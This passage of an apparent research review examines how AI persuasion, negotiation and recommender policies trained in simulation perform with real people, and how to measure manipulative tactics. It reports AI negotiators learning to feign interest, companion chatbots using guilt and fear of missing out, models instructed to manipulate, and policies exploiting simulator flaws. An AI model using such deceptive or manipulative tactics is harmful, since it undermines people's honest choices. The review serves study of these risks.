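| All three | 60 of 81 (74%) | 121 of 162 (75%) |

DiPS came last with simulated residents and first with people, even though the simulation looks almost perfect in the bottom row. A developer who chose an operator by its simulated score would have dropped the one that did best in the human test.

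The ranking of the operators is very uncertain, however. With people, DiPS beat the zero-shot operator by 3.7 percentage points. If all the conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −12 to 19 points, and the chance that DiPS is actually better would be about two in three. In simulation, the zero-shot operator led by 18.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 42. The reversal could also be due to chance, because the 22-point change in DiPS's lead between simulation and people has an interval from −6 to 50. The evidence that DiPS gained on the retrieval operator is a little stronger (31 points, with an interval from 2 to 61), but this is one of three possible comparisons, which weakens it.

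Detecting a true difference of 3.7 points would take about 1,850 conversations per operator. Each participant talked to all three operators, so an analysis comparing each participant's three outcomes might need fewer.

The definition of success also changed between the two tests. In simulation, human annotators read the transcripts and looked for a clear agreement and a workable plan. In the human test, participants reported whether the operator had convinced them. The close match between 74% and 75% could therefore be a coincidence. The participants also had assigned goals and were not at risk of losing a real house.

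Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge 90 simulated conversations, including nine with a tenth character whom the table leaves out. It agreed with the annotators on 72.2% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model counted fewer conversations as successes than the annotators did (55.6% against 67.8%), often because it treated a conditional agreement as undecided. It undercounted successes by 10 to 13 points for all three operators, so their order stayed the same.

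The human transcripts support the worry about unfamiliar replies. The operators succeeded in 77% to 84% of conversations where participants followed the expected script, but only 47% to 60% where participants made new demands or otherwise departed from it. Some of that gap may be because those participants were harder to persuade anyway. One character, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, needed somebody to send a vehicle. The automated operators often made plausible promises without arranging anything concrete, and they convinced only 9 of the 18 participants who played him. Human operators had convinced him in 27 of 29 earlier conversations, although experimenters played him in those.

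### A better simulator, or a better operator?

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the simulation had hidden the benefit of adapting to each resident, so they rebuilt it with simulated residents who had explicit conditions for leaving. The van driver, for example, would not agree without a definite transport plan. In 50 new conversations per operator, DiPS succeeded 92% of the time, the zero-shot operator 88% and the retrieval operator 78%. The three operators ranked the same way with people.

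This doesn't show that the new simulator is more accurate, because the researchers had already seen the human results when they built it and ran no further human test. They had also improved DiPS by adding to its prompt a description of the chosen strategy and information about residents' likely concerns.

They also tested DiPS without that description, the version closest to the one people had talked to. It succeeded in 80% of conversations according to the main results and 84% according to the appendix. Both figures are below the zero-shot operator's 88%, so the new order may come from the improved operator rather than the improved residents. But with 50 conversations each, these gaps are only two to four conversations. The average success rate of the three main operators also rose to 86%, further from the 75% in the human test.

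A fairer test would freeze the rebuilt simulator, use it to predict the order of several operators that people have never encountered, and then run those operators on people.

### Negotiators that people walked away from

The problem predates chatbots built on large language models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to bargain in text. Two players had to divide books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, which together were worth 10 points to that player, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

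The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of it to score as many points as possible against a frozen copy, which served as the simulated partner. They also tried a planning version, which generated ten candidates for each message, simulated five ways the negotiation might continue after each candidate, and sent the one with the best expected score.

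Each version then negotiated with people recruited online, who had been led to believe that their partner was human. The scores below are averages over all negotiations and count failures as 0.

| Version | Score with simulated partner | Score with people | Deals with simulated partner | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
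| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Relative to imitation, the transfer ratio is −0.4/1.7 = −0.24 for reinforcement learning, 0.5/1.9 = 0.26 for planning and −0.1/2.9 = −0.03 for the two combined. The combined version had the largest gain in simulation but no gain with people, although small differences, such as 4.6 versus 4.7, could be due to chance.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pursuing a goal outperformed imitation in negotiations with people. This is true of completed deals, where the combined version scored 8.0 points and the imitation version 6.2, which would give a respectable transfer ratio of 0.69. But that measure leaves out failed negotiations, which are the strategy's main drawback, as in the earlier example of the pushy assistant. Over all negotiations, only the version that used planning alone beat imitation.

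The transcripts help to explain the failures. The trained negotiators often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the simulated partner, which seldom ended a negotiation without a deal, but people often preferred no points to giving in. Similarly, Chen's simulated customers stayed interested when real ones did not. If the researchers paid these participants the same as those in the original negotiations (15 cents, plus 5 cents for a top score), refusing a deal cost them very little. People with more at stake might have given in more often.

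Another habit looks like a simulator artifact that came from the training data. The combined version sometimes opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which real partners found frustrating. In the original negotiations, messages that began this way usually came at the end, and the other person rarely went on bargaining. The researchers suggest that the simulated partner had learned this pattern, which would make the habit seem useful in simulation.

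The best-known result is that the negotiators learned to feign interest. In one example, a negotiator that earned points only for hats first asked for the books as well. It then gave up the books as if this were a concession, and its human partner accepted. The negotiator scored all 10 possible points and the person scored 6. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of this behaviour, which nobody had programmed. However, they did not compare negotiations with and without it, so they do not show that the deception worked on people.

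### Training with hindsight

A simulated user can also supply the missing half of a real conversation. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, started with 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give up to $2 to the charity Save the Children. They created new training conversations from these in three steps:

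1. A language model read a finished conversation and suggested something better for the persuader to say at an earlier point. This is easier in hindsight, because the model can see how the other person reacted.
2. A second model, fitted to the real conversations, wrote how the rest might have gone. Models without this fitting were too agreeable. The researchers also fitted a version to the least successful quarter of conversations so that some simulated listeners would be hard to persuade.
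3. A language model estimated the donation.

The researchers then used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of records, to train a persuader on the original and rewritten conversations. They tested it on 15 people, who could keep whatever they did not donate, and on GPT-3.5 playing four kinds of potential donor.

| Persuader | Average donation, people | Average donation, simulated users |
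|---|---|---|
| Prompted to pick a strategy at each turn | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| Prompted to search ahead | $0.42 | $0.35 |
| Imitation of successful human persuaders | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Imitation of the best rewritten conversations | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on wholly invented conversations | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning on rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The fully trained persuader came first both in simulation and with people. Its lead over the better of the two prompted persuaders was 45 cents in simulation but only 6 cents with people, a transfer ratio of 0.13. Both imitators beat both prompted persuaders in simulation but lost to both with people.

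The donations do not support Hong and colleagues' claim that their method greatly outperforms existing ones with real people. Even if every participant had three independent conversations with each persuader, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-cent lead would run from about −19 to 31 cents. There may have been fewer conversations, because the paper reports nine per person, enough for three conversations with only three of the six persuaders. The researchers claim statistical significance only for the simulated donations, which came from 400 conversations per persuader.

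They attribute the larger simulated gain to the mix of users, since half of the simulated users were unfriendly or skeptical, a higher share than among the participants. Researchers could check this plausible explanation by recruiting people with the same mix of attitudes or by reweighting the simulated results to match the participants.

*RLHS* (2025) uses hindsight for nearly the opposite purpose. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a chatbot on ratings that people give right after reading its replies, so the chatbot can score well by sounding helpful. *RLHS* shows evaluators a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it, then trains the chatbot on their feedback.

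*RLHS* reports tests on three simulated consultancy tasks and experiments with people. In both, the method improved utility (how well the advice served the user) compared with training on immediate feedback, while satisfaction stayed high. This is encouraging because the tests measure people's benefit separately from their approval, which Williams and colleagues' simulated ratings could not do. But the training is only as good as the simulated outcomes, and the paper cautions that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of decisions that unfold over many stages.

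### When simulated targets are too hard to persuade

Most of the errors so far have made strategies look more effective than they were, but a simulated target can also be immune to influence that works on people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers prompted o3 to persuade and did not train it against their simulated target, so the study tests the target and does not replay a learned policy.

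In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, and the target is missing four of them. Two of the missing facts would make the persuader's proposal the target's best choice, but revealing all four would make a different proposal best. A good persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, then reveal the right facts and withhold the others. In half of the games, the persuader could see from the start what the target knew and wanted.

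The first target was a program with fixed values, which changed its choice only if the facts it learned made another proposal better. Next, the researchers assigned values to human targets and paid them a bonus for choosing well. The last targets were people who used their own values. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, target's views hidden | o3, target's views shown | Human persuader, views hidden | Human persuader, views shown |
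|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the target's views were hidden, o3 did no better against the program than revealing facts at random, which would succeed at most 7.5% of the time. A developer who had tested o3 only on the program would have concluded that it could not persuade a target it knew little about. With people, it succeeded about half the time. The simulated effect is too close to zero to calculate a transfer ratio. Human persuaders clearly beat o3 against the program, while o3 led with human targets, though that lead was not statistically significant.

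To check whether people were responding to something other than the facts, the researchers worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a person. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3's messages and the human persuaders' messages would each have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Across all games with people's own values, o3 persuaded people in 66% of games but would have persuaded the program in 12%. Human persuaders succeeded with people in 45% and would have persuaded the program in 4%.

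Not all of this difference is gullibility. In the games with assigned values, people chose the same proposal as the program would have in 61% of cases, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one in the remaining 19%. When two proposals were tied, the program always kept its first choice, whereas people may have chosen the one the persuader wanted. People could also volunteer what they wanted to know, which the program never did. In the games with people's own values, persuaders may have changed what their targets cared about. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls on AI can hide problems. But the researchers inferred these values from a short survey, so some apparent changes may be measurement errors.

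The samples are also small. Moore and colleagues excluded half of the completed conversations with assigned values and about 60% of those with people's own values, because the target's first choice did not fit their values. The exclusions happened before any persuasion, but they mean the 94% figure is based on only 18 conversations. When the researchers relaxed the exclusions, o3 still beat human persuaders in conversations where it could see people's own views.

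A target that responds only to facts will never reward flattery, reframing or sheer volume of argument. Training against it would not teach a policy these tactics, and a policy that already used them would look harmless.

### Persuaders that people have yet to meet

Newer training methods have produced much larger gains in simulation, without any test on people. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small language model to persuade a larger one that played people with hidden reasons for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. Their method, PROBE-RPO, rewards the persuader at every turn as well as at the end. After each reply, the researchers make a temporary copy of the conversation and ask the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, such as whether they feel more open to the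 proposal. The belief score *B* is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the three questions. The reward for turn *t* is half the change in that score:

*r*ₜ = (*B*ₜ − *B*ₜ₋₁)/2

The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without turn-by-turn rewards and 25.8% for the best untrained model. The trained persuader learned to ask about the other person's concerns first and then offer concrete plans.

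This may be good persuasion, but the simulation's rules also reward it. The simulated person accepts once every important concern has been resolved, and becomes permanently resistant to a strategy that the persuader repeats more than twice without progress. The researchers adapted these rules from psychological theories but chose details such as the repetition limit themselves. The persuader also won full acceptance in 75% and 45% of scenarios with two language models it had not trained against. This makes it less likely that the persuader exploits a quirk of one model, though the models may share a weakness.

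Even within the simulation, a change in belief did not guarantee a change in behaviour. When the researchers doubled the weight on the turn-by-turn reward, the final belief score was as high as before, but full acceptance fell to 30.0%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether the results transfer to people. A replay with human participants would have to measure both what they believe and what they do, since researchers can't directly read a person's probability of answering "yes" during the conversation.

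Having people read the simulated conversations is not a substitute for testing the strategies on them. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model with 31 strategies from psychology and behavioural economics, including scarcity and time pressure. It persuaded 83.3% of simulated donors, versus 76.0% for a version with 10 strategies. It also persuaded half of those who started as explicit non-donors. The researchers had stopped telling the simulated donors to resist because that instruction made their replies biased and repetitive.

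Two annotators then compared finished conversations from each version. They found the version with more strategies more persuasive in 72.5% of comparisons and less persuasive in 18.7%, although their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.375. The annotators judged how persuasive a conversation looked but were not asked for money themselves, and a simulated donor produced half of each conversation. People may admire an appeal that they would refuse if they received it, so these ratings don't show whether the extra strategies would raise more money from real people.

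## Turning learned behaviour into tactics for controlled experiments

A replay can show that a policy influences people, but not which part of its behaviour is responsible. This is why nobody knows whether feigning interest helped Lewis and colleagues' negotiators. In a tactic experiment, the researcher identifies what training added to the policy's behaviour, picks one element, and randomly assigns people to conversations with or without that element.

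### From transcripts to a list of tactics

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Sample conversations from the system before and after training, with the same simulated users and opening messages for both.
2. Read part of the sample and write a codebook, which defines each tactic and explains how to decide borderline cases.
3. Remove anything that reveals which version produced a conversation, shuffle the rest, and have at least two people code them independently.
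4. Measure how well the coders agree, and rewrite or drop the codes on which they don't.
5. Find the codes that became more common with training.
6. Write matched conditions that differ in one of these tactics, and check on pilot conversations that the system delivers it.
7. Randomly assign participants to the conditions.

Suppose coders compare 200 conversations from the shopping assistant before training with 200 from afterwards. These invented figures show the share of conversations that contain each behaviour:

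| Code | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 22% | 45% |
| False urgency | 3% | 31% |
| Comparison of prices | 64% | 61% |
| Questions about the customer's needs | 58% | 29% |

Flattery and false urgency are the obvious candidates, but the last row matters too. A policy can influence people by no longer doing something, as when Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful act. The codebook therefore needs codes for omissions.

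If the codebook has 30 codes, one or two may appear to become more common by chance, so researchers should confirm the increase on new transcripts. A code can also become more common as a by-product of something else that training rewarded. An easy way to check is to remove the tactic from the policy's messages in simulation and see whether the reward falls.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) moved from transcripts to experiments in its study of commercial apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. The researchers had GPT-4o play users who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, and collected 1,200 farewells. The apps responded to 37% of them with one of six manipulative tactics, such as guilt or fear of missing out. The researchers had no earlier versions of the apps for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether training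 had produced the tactics.

In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity explained the increase better than enjoyment did. The same tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so a developer who measured only time spent in the app would have missed these effects.

### Codebooks, and who applies them

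Researchers can start from an existing list of tactics, which makes studies easier to compare. El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy of manipulative mechanisms is the source of the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging or scapegoating another group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
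- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Akbulut and colleagues chose these eight because outside experts considered them the most serious threats to people's ability to decide for themselves. Training may teach other behaviours, such as leaving out drawbacks, that a coder using only this list would probably miss. It is safer to combine an established list with codes drawn from the transcripts.

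Some definitions also depend on facts that the transcript doesn't contain. Urgency is false only if the deadline isn't real, and an appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents the danger. Coders need these facts, or they will end up judging how forceful a message sounds.

Percentage agreement makes the coding of rare tactics look more reliable than it is. Suppose two coders each find false urgency in 8 of 100 replies but agree on 3 of them. They disagree about 10 replies and so agree on 90%. But two coders who each picked 8 replies at random would agree about 85% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853) = 0.32.

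A language model can code far more transcripts than people can, but its errors need the same scrutiny. Akbulut and colleagues tested their model on clear examples that experts had labelled, and it was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time.

On a small sample from the harder set, the researchers also compared experts with the model and with lay raters, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The experts' alpha was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with lay raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had captured a more stable idea of manipulation than lay people. But an alpha of 0.15 is still very low, which suggests that the borderline cases had no settled answer.

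Coding errors can make a change look smaller than it is. Suppose training raises the true rate of a tactic from 2% to 10% of replies, and the model coding the replies detects 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 5% of other replies. The measured rate would rise from 6.7% to 13.5%, so a fivefold increase would look like a doubling. Errors can also create a false change if, for example, training makes replies longer and the coding model wrongly flags long replies more often. Experts should therefore code a random sample of replies from before and after training, and researchers should report the coding model's error rates separately for each.

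### Switching one tactic on

The versions with and without a tactic should match in three other respects, because each can change people's choices:

- Length. A longer message has more room for argument. If the false-urgency version of the shopping assistant has an extra sentence, the other version needs one too, perhaps about how to contact customer service.
- Factual content. Since a prompt to argue with facts made Hackenburg and colleagues' models more persuasive, both versions should give the same prices, features and drawbacks, apart from any false claim that is the tactic itself.
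- Tone. A message that warns of a deadline may also sound colder. Raters who don't know the purpose of the study can score each version for warmth and confidence, and the researcher can revise the messages until the scores match. If the tactic *is* a tone, as with flattery, the researcher can match only the aspects of tone that aren't part of it.

Researchers can deliver a tactic either by inserting a fixed sentence or by instructing a language model to use it. A fixed sentence guarantees that every participant gets the tactic, but it may not fit the conversation. Instructing a model gives more natural messages but less control. When Akbulut and colleagues instructed Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people, about 70% of its replies contained none of the eight tactics.

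Uneven delivery shrinks the measured effect. If 80% of conversations in the urgency condition contain false urgency and 10% in the control condition do, the conditions differ by 70 percentage points. A tactic that raises purchases by 5 points would appear to raise them by 3.5. Dividing 3.5 by 0.7 recovers the full effect, as long as the instruction changed nothing else that affects purchases and the tactic works equally well on everyone. Researchers should not simply drop conversations where delivery failed. If the model mentioned the deadline only to hesitant customers, dropping the rest would leave the urgency condition with a higher share of hesitant customers than the control condition.

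### Two tactics at once

A 2 × 2 design randomly assigns people to one of four versions, which use neither tactic, only the first, only the second, or both. In this invented experiment, 5,000 customers use each version of the shopping assistant, and the table shows the share who buy the premium plan.

| | No false urgency | False urgency |
|---|---|---|
| No flattery | 41% | 42% |
| Flattery | 41% | 46% |

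Alone, flattery adds nothing and false urgency adds 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to 2.9. Together they add 5 points. The interaction is the effect of urgency with flattery minus its effect without flattery:

(46 − 41) − (42 − 41) = 4 points

Its interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.7. One possible explanation is that customers who have just received a compliment are more willing to believe the assistant about the deadline.

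The effect of false urgency averages 3 points over both rows, which describes neither situation well, so researchers should report all four percentages. An experiment that compared each tactic only with the neutral assistant would have found no significant effect of either tactic. Interactions need much larger samples than main effects, as the earlier calculations for comparing tactics showed.

### Why a null result does not clear the policy

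A single-tactic experiment leaves out the policy's timing as well as its combination of tactics. De Freitas and colleagues studied messages that arrive just as a user tries to leave. The same appeal to guilt might have no effect halfway through a conversation. The tactic also matters only when a user tries to leave, and in three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations.

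A learned policy may also target only certain users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with the 2% of simulated users who rewarded bad advice. If a tactic made such people 40 percentage points more likely to act on bad advice and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect in a random sample would be 0.8 points, too small for a typical experiment to detect.

For these reasons, a null result shows at most that the tactic has little effect when added to a neutral system at the moments the researcher chose. Removing the tactic from the full policy is a better test of its role there. Suppose 46% of customers buy from the trained assistant, 41% buy from the untrained one, and 42% buy from the trained assistant when the researcher removes false urgency. The tactic then adds 4 points within that policy, even if it adds only 1 point to a neutral assistant. Another condition could use the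 tactic equally often but at random moments, to measure how much the policy's timing contributes.

### Google DeepMind's studies

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies, one for each combination of three domains and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro or read the flip cards, and then rated their view again.

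The researchers then measured whether participants would sign a petition or consult an adviser, and whether they would give up or risk part of a bonus for a cause, an investment or a trial of a supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants learned the study's true purpose in a debriefing.

The table shows percentages calculated from the study's counts. People counted as "strengthened" began neutral or on the side that the model or cards favoured, and moved at least halfway from their first rating to that end of the scale. Those counted as "switched" began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

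| Domain | Outcome | Flip cards | Model with a goal | Model instructed to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy | Gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Sought advice | 17% | 19% | 20% |
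| Finance | Risked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Sought advice | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Compared with the cards, the model affected beliefs most in finance and least in health. Its effect in finance looks large partly because the finance cards strengthened hardly anyone's views. On its own, the manipulative version strengthened views most often in health (59%) and least often in finance (49%). Participants also found the model less helpful and more repetitive in health, which the researchers suggest may be due to its safety training.

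The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference on three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened views in finance and both belief measures in health. The manipulative version was numerically ahead on all twelve, so the instruction might have a small added effect that the studies could not reliably detect.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success, but they counted tactics only in the policy conversations. There, the instruction more than tripled the share of replies that contained a tactic but raised the share of strengthened views by only about 1 point (95% confidence interval roughly −4 to 6). No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour, and the associations with belief change were mixed. In finance and health, the instruction did make some difference to outcomes, but its effect on the frequency of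 tactics is unknown.

Indian participants also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to commit to an action. However, these comparisons pooled people who had talked to the model with people who had read the cards, so they don't show that manipulation by AI works differently in India. People there may just respond differently to the questions.

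The team also had the model discuss policy with simulated participants. In these conversations, 64.5% of replies contained a manipulative tactic under the manipulative prompt and 22.3% did under the other prompt, both more than twice the rates with people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Counts from simulated transcripts may therefore overstate how often people would encounter these tactics, so researchers should count them again in the human conversations.

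In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the studies, King (2026) says the company is releasing the materials so that others can run the same tests. King also cautions that behaviour in these controlled settings does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

### Why a simulated benchmark found the opposite

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger link between manipulation and its effects. The researchers had 13 language models each hold 1,000 four-turn conversations with GPT-4o, which played a user with particular weaknesses. Each model was told about those weaknesses and had a hidden goal. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10 and the user's resistance from 0 (complete surrender) to 1 (full independence). The total manipulation score correlated with resistance at about −0.89, so more manipulation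 went with less resistance.

| | Akbulut and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | People | GPT-4o playing a user |
| Measure of manipulation | Whether each of eight tactics occurred | Strength of 15 strategies |
| Measure of success | Participants' own ratings and choices | A language model's rating of resistance |
| Unit of the correlation | One conversation | Average of 200 conversations |

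The two results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The strong correlation in *CogManip* also has several explanations unrelated to how people respond. The same model scored manipulation and resistance in a single answer, so a conversation it rated as manipulative could easily get a low resistance score too. The simulated user's instructions also gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted its weaknesses. The researchers had therefore written susceptibility into the simulation, as with the polarisation rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender.

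Averaging also strengthens the correlation, which is calculated from 65 points, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario. Each point averages 200 conversations, which removes most of the variation between individual conversations. If differences between these 65 groups accounted for 10% of the variation in each score, and the scores were unrelated within each group, the correlation across individual conversations would be only about −0.09. The manipulation scores are uncertain too, since their correlation with human annotators' scores was 0.459.

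The studies point in opposite directions on emotional pressure. In *CogManip*, emotional blackmail had the strongest link with low resistance (−0.81). In the DeepMind policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change. Simulated users may give in to pressure that real people resent, though the DeepMind correlation may also reflect appeals made to participants who were already resisting.

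Yue and colleagues came closer to an experiment when they changed the assistant's instructions. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered its score for emotional blackmail by 1.0 points and its score for encouraging dependency by 1.4 points, and resistance rose. But the frequency of several other strategies also changed, so the rise in resistance can't be attributed to either of these two.

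### Does a list of strategies help?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot manipulates people more effectively when given an explicit list of strategies (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the strategy-equipped agent had the same goal plus a list of strategies from psychology and social science.

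Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. They rated one good option and three harmful ones before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table shows how often their preference shifted to a harmful option, including shifts from one harmful option to another.

| Decision | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Strategy-equipped agent |
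|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures for the first two agents, 35.8% and 62.3%. With either set of figures, the hidden goal had a large effect and adding the list had no detectable further effect. But with roughly 115 decisions per group, the 95% confidence interval for the list's effect on financial decisions runs from about −14 to 11 percentage points, and it would be wider after accounting for each person making three decisions. The study therefore can't rule out a sizeable benefit from the list.

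The results for ratings were more mixed. In financial decisions, the strategy-equipped agent raised ratings of the promoted option by 0.68 standard deviations compared with the neutral agent, and the plain manipulative agent raised them by 0.48. In emotional decisions, the plain manipulative agent raised them more, by 0.56 compared with 0.34 for the strategy-equipped agent. In financial decisions, 28.9% of participants who talked to the strategy-equipped agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the plain manipulative agent. The list of strategies may have made the manipulation easier to notice, which could have offset some of the list's benefit.

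Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, even without sophisticated tactics. Their results support the claim about the hidden objective better than the claim about tactics. The plain manipulative agent was also instructed to consider the participant's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy, and GPT-4o could have produced many of the listed strategies without the list. The researchers report how often the strategy-equipped agent used each strategy, but not how often the plain one did. If both agents used much the same tactics, the experiment tested the value of the list, not of the tactics. Coding both agents' messages with the same codebook would show whether they did.

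## Live A/B tests of recommenders trained or judged in simulation

A company that trains a recommender on simulated users can test it on its own customers, who spend real money and can leave at any time. The test can involve millions of people, but it usually measures only what they do.

### From simulator to full release

A cautious path has six steps:

1. Fit the simulated users to logs, preferably from a period when the service chose some of its actions at random.
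2. Train the policy on these simulated users, with a penalty or limit that keeps it close to actions that are common in the logs.
3. Score the policy on a different simulated user from the one it trained on.
4. Release it to a small random share of customers while a comparison group keeps the current recommender.
5. Watch the guardrail measures. These are outcomes that must not get worse even if the main outcome improves, such as cancellations, complaints and refunds.
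6. Widen the release in stages, and leave a small group on the old recommender after launch to reveal slow effects.

A small first stage can detect only large problems. Suppose 2% of customers normally cancel within a month. With 4,000 customers in each group, the company has about 80% power to detect a rise to 3%, but it would need about 81,000 per group to detect a rise to 2.2% with the same power. A one-week stage would also miss most of the month's cancellations.

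### Novelty, interference and short tests

People often click on something because it is new. If a recommender raises clicks by 6% in its first week, 3% in its second and 1% by its fourth, a one-week test will measure only the 6%. Plotting the effect by the number of days since each person first saw the new version shows whether the effect is fading. Newly registered users are a useful check, because neither version is familiar to them.

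A short test can also miss influence that builds up slowly. If the strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned took weeks to increase clicks from real readers, a one-week test would record only the initial drop in clicks.

Interference can also make an A/B test misleading, because the test assumes that the version one customer gets does not affect anyone else. Suppose a shop has 100 units of a popular lamp, and each half of its customers would normally buy 50. With a new recommender, one half buys 60, which leaves 40 for the other half. The test shows a 50% advantage, but a full launch would still sell only 100 lamps.

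Interference can also hide an effect. If both recommenders keep learning from everyone's clicks, the old one's recommendations become more like the new one's, and the measured difference between them shrinks. Assigning whole cities or time periods to each version reduces both kinds of error but leaves far fewer units to compare.

### A search engine trained on learned customers

In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for the search engine of Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. They first ran a random policy on some of Taobao's real traffic and used the roughly 400 million resulting records to build simulated customers in two stages.

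In the first stage, one neural network generated customers, each with a profile and a search request, while another was trained to tell them apart from real ones. The researchers added terms to the first network's training objective that rewarded a realistic mix of customer types, because without them it produced mainly the most common types.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the simulated customers' behaviour together with an imitation of the search engine, so that the customers would also respond realistically to search engines other than the one in the logs. They rewarded interactions that another network could not distinguish from recorded ones. On each page of results, a simulated customer could buy something, turn the page or leave.

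The simulated customers were still most accurate when a new policy resembled the old one, but such a policy offers little improvement. Shi and colleagues therefore let the policy stray at a price. Its action was a vector *a*, a list of numbers that determined how the engine ranked products. Most vectors in the logs were short, so the researchers reduced the reward for long ones:

*r*′ = *r* / (1 + *ρ* · max(‖*a*‖ − *μ*, 0))

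Here *r* is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, ‖*a*‖ is the length of the action vector, *μ* is the length at which the penalty starts, and *ρ* sets how strong the penalty is. With the researchers' settings (*ρ* = 1 and *μ* = 0.01), a purchase after an action of length 1.01 earned half the normal reward.

In tests on real customers, the policy trained with the penalty consistently sold more than the one trained without it. This suggests that the policy trained without the penalty had learned to exploit errors in the simulated customers. The penalty is crude, though, because a short vector can still be unusual.

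In live tests, 10.1% of result pages under the simulation-trained policy led to a purchase, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% under two policies learned directly from the logs. Revenue was more than 2% higher. Shi and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these tests. If page views were independent, detecting the smaller difference would take about 156,000 page views per group, which is not many for a site of Taobao's size. A bigger limitation is that both comparison policies mainly imitated actions that had preceded purchases, so the tests don't show whether the simulation-trained policy beat Taobao's regular search engine.

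The gain is also unlikely to come from a learned strategy for changing customers' tastes. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises Virtual Taobao because the engine's actions don't affect what the user does in the next round. When a simulated customer left, the program drew a new one at random, regardless of what the engine had shown. Training could reward a sale during the current search, but not a change in what customers would want next time.

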